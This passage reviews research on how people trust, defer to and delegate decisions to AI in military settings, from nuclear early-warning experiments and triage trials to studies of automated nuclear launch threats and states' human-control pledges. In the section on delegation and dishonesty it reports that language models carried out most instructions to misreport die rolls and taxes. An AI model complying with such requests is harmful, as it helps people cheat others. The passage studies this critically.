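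Because the groups were small, the increase of about 23 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points. If two of the eleven people who struck had held back, the difference from the group with no machine would not have been statistically significant.

A bigger weakness is that no group received the same advice from a person. Burga points out that a credible human analyst might have swayed people just as much, in which case the experiment would have measured trust in a good adviser rather than a bias towards machines. This is quite likely. In the aircraft experiment, the young people in Kahn and colleagues' public sample and the cadets both switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice came from an algorithm or an analyst. If so, a government that trained its officials to be suspicious only of AI would be addressing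 the wrong problem, because deferring to a human analyst is just as dangerous when the analyst is wrong.

The participants were also unlike the people who would handle a real warning. About 68 per cent said they had no significant relevant expertise, 7 per cent knew about nuclear security, and 9 per cent had a connection to the armed forces. An officer who had spent years with a warning system might know its faults, as Petrov did, or might have stopped expecting it to fail.

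### Practising with a machine that fails

In Burga's experiment, one earlier failure brought strikes back to the level of the group with no machine. This may be the experiment's most useful result, and Burga suggests simulating such failures when training people who will use nuclear warning systems. Doing so would be easy, because an instructor would only have to add a false alarm to an exercise.

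A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people follow more bad advice from automation that is always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. If so, improving a machine can make its remaining errors more dangerous, because people stop looking for them. This supports the argument that a usually reliable adviser weakens the habit of checking, although four practice crises are too few to show that anyone has lost a skill.

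Burga's final test included only a false alarm. People who had seen the machine fail were right to doubt it in that crisis, but they might also have doubted a true warning. The experiment cannot distinguish people who had learned to weigh the machine's output against the indicators from people who had just started ignoring it. Someone trained only on false alarms might reject the machine's output when it is right, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

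The two groups had also worked with machines that had different records. Trusting a machine less after it gets one crisis in four badly wrong is good calibration. A real warning system might fail once in ten thousand days, and people who trained in an exercise where it failed one time in four would learn to trust it too little.

A better test would end with several crises, some with true warnings and some with false ones. Successful training would reduce strikes after false warnings without making people ignore true ones. Researchers would also need to repeat the test months later, because participants in Burga's experiment faced the fifth crisis soon after seeing the failure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations should combine training with changes to system design and to the procedures for using the systems. Such changes would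 help if training wears off. For example, a warning system could prompt the officer for an estimate before displaying its own.

### Advice about whose lives matter

All of these experiments concern questions of fact, such as whose aircraft is approaching or whether an attack is coming. Strategic decisions also depend on how much a leader values different outcomes, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect humans to keep making those value judgments. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a test of whether a machine can influence them too.

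For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped them check targets. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and their comments suggest that the death tolls ran into the millions.

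Each cadet answered three times: before any advice, after the assistant recommended the fewest deaths overall (which meant more civilian deaths), and after the same assistant recommended the fewest civilian deaths. The first recommendation changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant, just under half of each group. When the assistant reversed its advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, and 16 of them returned to their original answers.

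The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, but with so few cadets, the true gap could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Also, no group worked with a robot for only a day, so the three months together may have made no difference.

The cadets' explanations did not match their behaviour very well. Several cadets with a robot adviser said they did not trust a computer's morals, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Yet as a group, the cadets with a robot adviser shifted their answers as far as those with a human one. An officer who says in a questionnaire that machines should stay out of moral questions may sincerely believe this and still change an answer when a machine supplies an argument.

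Even so, the experiment probably overstates how easily a machine can change someone's values. The cadets answered the same question three times within a short period, and they could have taken each new recommendation as a hint about which answer the researchers might want. Nobody answered repeatedly without advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. Most cadets changed their answers again as soon as the advice changed, which suggests that the machine influenced their answers without changing what they cared about. But even a temporary influence could be enough to affect a president's decision if it had to be made by morning.

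### Which results bear on strategy

Only Burga's participants made a strategic decision, because they had to choose whether to start a war. The cadets with the robot assistant made a value judgement on a strategic scale, but the war had already begun and they did not choose its aims. Identifying aircraft, firing a missile from a drone and shooting an armed stranger are all tactical decisions. Those experiments are relevant to strategy mainly because they suggest that people defer to a machine when they are unsure, when they cannot check its advice, and when they believe that someone has tested it.

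Burga says real leaders might defer less than the participants did, because they would probably think harder with millions of lives at stake and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they might also defer more, because they would be under far more stress, a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that no person could read in time, and they or their officers might have had years of good experience with it.

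The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas cabinet members can challenge a bad forecast together, or each assume that someone else has checked it. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation could tell staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, which experiments on individuals cannot detect. The experiments also left the final choice with a person, so they do not show whether anyone would give it up.

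Burga's participants could judge the machine by how it performed in four earlier crises of the same kind, but a president would have to judge it by exercises or by its success at other work, such as finding ships. None of these experiments tested whether people who have watched a machine find ships correctly for a year will also trust its predictions of what the enemy is about to do.

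## When people hand a decision over to a machine

Other researchers have asked people to hand a decision over to a machine, or paid them according to how well they did with its help. The closest military case involves triage (deciding which casualties to treat first).

### Delegating to a machine with the same priorities

Triage decisions often have no right answer, and experienced medics may disagree about whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, or whether to favour a casualty from their own unit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment to find out whether people would leave such decisions to a machine that shared their priorities. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

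Researchers first need a machine whose priorities they can adjust. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios for testing whether a model can be adjusted in this way. Each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, and the model has to choose the answer that matches the level the researchers specify.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The experiment covered four priorities: how far people favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected themselves, and went looking for more casualties instead of treating those they had found. It worked roughly as follows:

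1. Participants made triage decisions, which the researchers used to score their priorities.
2. The researchers selected one AI with priorities close to the participant's and one with very different priorities. They also included a baseline AI that they had not adjusted to anyone.
3. Participants read the decisions each AI had made and rated their trust in it.
4. They chose whether to delegate to the matching AI or the baseline AI.

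Participants picked the matching AI in 85 per cent of these choices. This figure does not show how often they would delegate, because they had to pick one of the two machines and could not keep the decision themselves. A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a large majority, since a medic who barely prefers one machine still has to choose it. The correlation between shared priorities and trust was weak, at about 0.23, so the match explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings.

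In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials using DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. The army's 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to the airborne forces archive ParaData. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how participants worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality. They then read the decisions of a supposed lead medic, whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and decided whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate.

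Dstl told participants only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This separates the effect of shared priorities from people's opinions of machines, but the trials therefore tested delegation to what participants thought was a human colleague. A medic who would entrust casualties to a like-minded colleague might refuse to entrust them to software. Dstl's March 2026 account does not include the number of participants or how many delegated, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

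Evidence from civilians is mixed. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in DARPA's programme with 263 people who had no medical training. When an AI made the same choice as the participant had made in a similar case, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the AI and the participant agreed. In their data, however, removing the explanations lowered trust more when the two disagreed, though chance could easily account for the difference.

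A larger experiment measured how often people delegated and found that matching ChatGPT to their preferences did not make them delegate more. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money, in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. Some players first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, so that ChatGPT could decide as they would. They delegated 39 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for players without this option.

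The personalisation may have been too weak. Players rated how well the AI represented the person it was playing for, on a scale from 0 to 4, at 1.94 with personalisation and 1.54 without it. The medics also had decisions to read, which are better evidence of shared priorities than a statement that the software will take seven answers into account.

### When a close match is not close enough

People can misjudge how well a machine's priorities match their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) presents a simple model of this danger. In this model, the best action is ω + θ, where ω describes the situation and θ the person's priorities. The loss from any other action is the square of its distance from the best one.

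Suppose a machine assesses the situation perfectly, but its priorities differ from the person's by *d*. A person who delegates to it then loses *d*². A person who decides without first studying the situation, which would take effort, loses σ² on average, where σ² is the variance of ω. Delegating is therefore better than deciding uninformed if *d*² is smaller than σ².

If σ² is 4 and the person thinks *d* is 1, they expect to lose 1 by delegating and 4 by deciding themselves, so they delegate. If *d* is actually 3, they lose 9. The accompanying experiment found evidence that people expect a language model to choose as humans do, and as they would themselves. People who assume this will tend to underestimate *d* and delegate too much.

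Shared priorities are also not enough if the machine misreads the situation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person should weigh a machine's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Trusting a machine with every kind of problem would require almost perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its accuracy. A president who let a machine handle the blockade because it gave avoiding war the same priority she did could still end up at war if it mistook a warning shot for an attack.

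A president's priorities are also harder to copy than a medic's. A medic can make dozens of practice triage decisions in an afternoon, but a president may never have decided on a war, and may change her mind about what an island is worth once people start dying. If she is reckless, a machine that copies her priorities will not restrain her. DARPA's *In the Moment* programme aims for a theory that predicts delegation across domains, but McVay and colleagues name cyber defence as the possible next domain, and that is still very different from a cabinet deciding on war.

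### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid American adults to report the results of ten die rolls. Each report earned from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. An honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who lied by reporting a six every time earned 60.

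In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
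| Chose example data to train the machine, showing no cheating, some or a lot | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figure for the dial needs care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers that people or machines reported, so the way they counted honesty does not explain the result.

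They attribute this to people wanting to profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in a rule such as "if the die shows a one, report a six". Philosophers and psychologists often call this kind of separation from wrongdoing "moral distance".

The distance seems to come more from vague instructions than from using a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25 per cent asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. In a similar task, where the tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than they told human agents to declare (85.0 per cent).

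The language models followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so current models may refuse more or less often.

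A commander can also give vague instructions, such as telling planning software to reopen the sea route at the lowest cost. The software may return a plan to bomb a crowded port, which the commander never proposed. A human staff officer might object to the same order.

Köbis and colleagues did not study anyone like a commander. Their participants cheated anonymously for at most 25 cents, and in the die-roll task they harmed nobody except perhaps the researchers. Commanders work under the laws of war, other people read their orders, and they do not personally profit. They may also face much stronger pressure to win. The experiment supports designing military software so that users must state what it may and may not do, but the results cannot show how many commanders would exploit a vague instruction.

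There is also little sign that people are eager to delegate. In a second study, with 801 people, only about half of those offered a machine chose to use it. In the later studies, 74 per cent said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

### Delegation as a commitment

Acting through a machine can make people more cooperative when selfishness hurts everyone. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game that resembles the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. Six players each received 40 units of game money and paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. They kept what they had left if the pot reached 120 units, but otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all.

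If everyone pays 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. But a player who pays nothing keeps all 40 if the others make up the difference, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

In some groups, players chose one of five simple programs to play for them. Three each paid a fixed amount every round. A "reciprocal" program paid only if the others had paid a total of at least 10 in the previous round, and a "compensator" paid only if they had paid 10 or less. In other groups, players could set their program's rules themselves.

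| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Programs that people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Programs that people customised | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment. Once players have chosen one, they cannot change course if they feel betrayed or see a chance to save money. This would explain why the result differs from that of the die-roll experiment, where cheating brought a guaranteed gain and did not put a shared goal at risk.

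The evidence is thin, because two more successes among the 12 human groups would have closed most of the gap with the groups that used programs. Earnings also varied more when programs played. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that such inequality could discourage people from delegating even where it would help. Most players said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, although a larger share of those who had customised their program said they would delegate again.

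The researchers required these players to delegate, so the success rates do not show how many would have chosen to delegate. Being unable to change course could also be a disadvantage in a blockade. A president may commit to sending a convoy and learn an hour later that the rival wants to negotiate, whereas a player knows almost everything about the game before committing to pay 2 units.

### Whether the person improves the machine's decision

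Governments usually promise that machines will recommend and people will decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments to test how well such arrangements perform. They compared each human-AI combination with people working alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

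| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

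People therefore usually did better with a machine's help, but when the machine was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the machine alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached only 69 per cent, because people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together reached 90 per cent, apparently because people who were good at the task knew when to ignore the machine.

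Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons allowed the second calculation. People working with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

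If a machine became better than leaders at strategic decisions, keeping the promise of human control could make those decisions worse on average, because leaders could overrule the machine. But a government would need to know that the machine was better before giving up that control, and too few wars occur to establish that. The experiments also scored everyone against an agreed measure of success, so they could not assess a president who rejected an accurate plan because it pursued the wrong aim.

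The difference between creating and choosing is more useful in practice. In the blockade, it is a reason to ask software to draft options rather than pick one, though the evidence for a gain from creative work is still weak.

### Correcting the wrong thing after a failure

A leader who works with several AI systems must also decide which one to doubt when something goes wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Parakh and Feigh (2026) examined this with a naval game. Each of the 26 players commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's carrier. Players made a decision every minute, with 30 seconds to think, for up to seven minutes.

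Defence affected players' scores most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defensive adviser tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept the same approach to defence and switched to attacking later, which made less difference to the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser because they learned the result only after a long series of decisions.

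The players made unhelpful corrections, but it is less clear whom they blamed. Parakh and Feigh asked them to rate both advisers after each game but did not analyse the answers. They suggest that players may have held back attackers because they thought the carrier needed more protection. If so, the players identified the right problem but chose a poor remedy. The games also varied in difficulty, so a player might have lost mainly because the enemy was stronger. Players could see both sides' scores throughout, so the feedback was not entirely delayed.

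Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked about responsibility more directly. In the groups that mixed people and programs, 12 of the 15 people whose groups failed thought the humans had paid more, although the programs had paid very slightly more. About half of the people in successful groups thought the same. The sample is small, but the result fits a tendency to hold machines responsible for failure.

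Players in the naval game could try again under nearly the same rules. If a real convoy fails to break a blockade, a president may not know whether the forecast, the route or the timing was wrong, or whether a good plan failed because of bad luck. If the president then replaces the wrong system, the original error could remain in the next crisis.

### How these choices differ from a decision about war

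The experiments lack several features of a war decision that could change whether people delegate and how well it works.

| Task | Stakes | Feedback | Accountability | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage trials | Imaginary casualties | None, since there was no right answer | Only to the researchers | None |
| Die rolls | Up to 60 cents | In the same session | Anonymous | None |
| Naval game | Pay of $15 to $25 | A score during and after each game | Only to the researchers | Aircraft following a fixed script |
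| Collective-risk game | Up to 40 units of game money | After every round | Anonymous | None, but other players could free-ride |
| Games with ChatGPT | Earnings from one randomly chosen game | Payment at the end | Strangers who sometimes knew about the delegation | One other player |
| Decision on war | Lives, territory and perhaps the government's survival | Months or years later, and never for the option not taken | Voters, courts, allies and inquiries | A government that studies and adapts |

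Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to delegate. Someone may let a program report die rolls because the task is dull, but few presidents would delegate decisions about a war for that reason. A president might, however, want to share the blame for a terrible decision, a motive that is almost absent when only a few cents are at risk.

Dvorak and colleagues provide a small test of accountability. Players delegated 41 per cent of their decisions when their partners could not find out, and 38 per cent when they could. Visibility therefore reduced delegation slightly, but these players risked only a stranger's disapproval and some of their earnings. A leader who would have to defend the choice before a public inquiry might delegate much less, or might keep the delegation secret.

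The same experiment shows that delegation can change how the other side behaves. Players trusted a human partner 74 per cent of the time but trusted ChatGPT only 62 per cent of the time, even though ChatGPT was playing for a real person. In a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if they cooperate but each gains by betraying the other, cooperation fell from 56 per cent with a human partner to 49 per cent with ChatGPT. When players did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did with people. If governments reacted similarly, a rival might reject a ceasefire proposal from an AI when it would have accepted the same proposal from a human negotiator.

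A rival could also learn how the machine decides. In the collective-risk game, a player who discovered that someone's program was a compensator could pay less and let it make up some of the shortfall. A rival that knew a machine would order a convoy only after a blockade had lasted ten days could lift the blockade on the ninth day and start again. A government would have more time and motive to discover such a rule than the participants in these experiments had, and it would have spies. But in some cases a government might want its rival to know the rule, because a threat that nobody can call off may be more frightening.

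## Automated nuclear launch as a threat

A threat that nobody can call off is most useful to a government whose ordinary threats are hard to believe. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because firing a nuclear weapon at a rival that can fire back risks the attacker's own destruction, so leaders struggle to convince anyone that they would do it over a small piece of territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether such a threat becomes more convincing when a machine makes the launch decision. One of its three samples was made up of serving British Members of Parliament (MPs). The MPs responded as targets of the threat and were not asked whether Britain should let a machine launch its own weapons.

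### Brinkmanship and the game of chicken

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a way round the problem of unbelievable threats. Leaders who would never choose a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, such as putting their forces on hair-trigger alert, and hope that the other side gives in before anything goes wrong. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", though it is usually called brinkmanship.

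The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose one driver's scores are as follows (the numbers are made up):

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0 | −1 |
| **Keep going** | +1 | −100 |

If *q* is the chance that the other driver keeps going, swerving scores −*q* on average and driving on scores 1 − 101*q*, so swerving is better whenever *q* is above 1 per cent. A driver can push *q* close to 100 per cent for their opponent by throwing their own steering wheel out of the window, which political scientists call tying one's hands. This fails if the opponent doesn't see it, and if both drivers do it at once, they crash.

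Many nuclear threats have failed, although on these numbers almost any should work. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a country get its way except in self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its arsenal would make India accept the incursion, but India fought back. A target may resist because it is almost certain the threat is a bluff, or because it expects that giving in will leave it weaker against the next demand.

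Leaders can make a nuclear threat more credible in several ways, such as giving junior officers the authority to launch or making the threat in public so that backing down would be humiliating. But a person must still decide to fire, and may refuse. A computer launches when its preset conditions are met, even if launching is suicidal, unless its programmers designed it to take the consequences into account. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore predicted that people facing an automated threat would think nuclear use more likely and be more willing to back down.

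People still choose whether to build an automated launch system, turn it on and include an override. An override weakens the threat, because the target can expect a leader who can cancel the launch to do so. A government that wants the threat to have its full effect has to leave the launch decision entirely to the machine.

### How Dead Hand worked

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system that went part of the way. Its names were Dead Hand and Perimeter, and some form of it may still be in use. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked like this:

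1. Once someone had activated the system, a network of sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too.
4. It then transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

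The system was only partly automatic. It determined who could decide whether to launch, but left the decision to that official in the bunker, who could still refuse. The official would have had less reason for restraint than a leader in an ordinary crisis, because the country would apparently have already suffered a nuclear attack.

Dead Hand was also meant for defence. An enemy who hoped to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders in a surprise attack would have to consider that the official in the bunker could still launch a nuclear strike. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand for much the same reason. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different use, in which a country invades a neighbour and relies on an automatic system to keep the neighbour's allies from intervening.

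### The three experiments

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the second adds that the automatic system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz measure the threat's credibility by respondents' estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. Respondents also rated their support for British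 forces joining NATO in crossing it, and lower support meant a more effective threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions before collecting the data. The table shows the effect of automation in each study.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
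| Text said who would make the "final decision" | Yes | No | No |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher, apparently by about 13 points | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

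Only the first study fits the whole theory. Its respondents found the automated threat more believable and were less willing to defy it. Under that threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. People still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer clearly affected whether they would defy the threat. The effect on defiance may have shrunk because the new wording did not rule out Putin stopping the launch. Or there may have been a modest effect in both studies that reached statistical significance in only one.

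The MPs, who read the milder wording, responded in the opposite way. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they didn't think nuclear use was any more likely. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automatic system gave them a better excuse to abandon Estonia. If the second explanation is right, automation could also help the threatened side's leaders by making surrender easier to defend at home. The MPs were not asked for their reasons, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

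A third possibility is that the result arose by chance. A shift of 9 points in a sample of 117 amounts to roughly ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about twice in 100 studies. Schwartz and Horowitz also report three outcomes for the MPs, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. A common correction for testing three outcomes would put this result just short of significance. But they had predicted it, which makes a fluke less likely.

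In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about the research, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective". Their figures for credibility come from the public, while their figures for effectiveness come from the MPs, who were more willing to back down. They acknowledge that the results were inconsistent and call the effects "meaningful but modest".

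### Fear of accidents

The public's fear of accidents makes the first study harder to interpret. Backing down protects a country only to the extent that it lowers the risk of attack. Suppose someone puts the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 40 per cent if NATO crosses the line and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Backing down then lowers the risk by 30 points. Automation raised both kinds of estimate by about the same amount, which would bring these to about 52 and 23 per cent. Backing down would then lower the risk by about 29 points, so it would be no more worthwhile than before.

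Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade the target to give in. That makes sense if giving in ends the crisis and Russia then turns the system off. But as long as the system stays on, it could launch by accident even if NATO has given in, so a very unreliable system is a poor tool for coercion.

The MPs did not think an automated system was more likely to cause an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before using such a system. They add that leaders may therefore be less reluctant to adopt one than many people assume.

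Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that an automated threat would make the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. None of these effects appeared in the first study, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed people about as much as the questions could measure. A government that was going to make a nuclear threat anyway might therefore harden public opinion against itself only slightly more by automating the threat, at least in Britain.

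### Whether a government would do it

The experiments measured how people respond when an enemy delegates a launch decision. The results are evidence of an incentive to delegate, but not that any leader would act on it. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not. They expect the temptation to be strongest for a government that fears a strike on its leadership, thinks AI will speed up its defeat in a conventional war, or is already losing a war.

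Such a government might prefer to bluff. If automating nuclear launch makes a threat more effective, falsely claiming to have done so brings the same benefit without the danger, so rivals have good reason to doubt any such claim. The claim would also be difficult to prove, because no state would show an enemy the source code of its launch system. Past statements, spies, intercepted messages and a leader's known distrust of the army might help rivals judge whether it is true.

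Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim to have automated nuclear launch can work as a threat even if the other side is unsure it is true, and that a reasonable chance may be enough. This is consistent with the game of chicken, but they did not test it, because everyone who read the automated version also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Real leaders would have more doubt, so the effect on them could be smaller.

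The dangers for a government that delegates launch decisions are easier to establish. Without someone like Petrov on duty, a false warning could set off a launch. Automated flight-control software caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes in the 2010 "flash crash". Share prices recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. Hackers could also try to trigger a launch to start a war between two of their enemies, or disable the system so that its owner could not retaliate.

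In the scenario, Putin threatens to respond to attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the automated system reacts to any NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft that it detects. If it applied this rule literally, a missile test or a squadron's move to a Polish base could start a nuclear war without anyone firing at a Russian soldier. A human commander would probably recognize that neither is an attack. Programmers could write a narrower rule, but they would have to anticipate every such case.

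The risk of error also grows with time. If an automatic system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch each day, the risk would be about 6 per cent over a two-month crisis and about 31 per cent over a year. A leader desperate to win a short war might accept the 6 per cent risk, and might then find it hard to turn the system off while the enemy was still dangerous.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments worry about false alarms and also about missing a fast or stealthy strike. The second worry creates pressure for more automation. A state that fears losing its weapons before it can use them may adopt a policy of launching on warning, and machines make that policy quicker to carry out.

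### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will or should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
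| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (June 2022) |
| France, with Britain and the United States | Will maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) |
| China, with the United States | Affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024) |
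| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (2026, unofficial translation) |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it (undated) |

The United States, Britain and France share the strictest wording. It covers carrying out a decision as well as making it, so a machine that launched weapons by itself would break the promise. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no pledge of this kind. Russia's later statement goes some way towards one, but a Russian president who personally turned on an automatic system could still claim that human judgement had played the decisive part. "Human control over the decision" could be read in a similar way, if "the decision" means the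 decision to activate the system.

Su and colleagues found broad agreement among governments that people should keep control, but no clear definition of which actions that covers. Some states may take this to mean a human in the loop, and others a human who only supervises. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient because it comes with no agreed rules or means of holding anyone to account.

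The nuclear powers have also resisted letting others turn their statements into an obligation. In December 2025, a resolution of the UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

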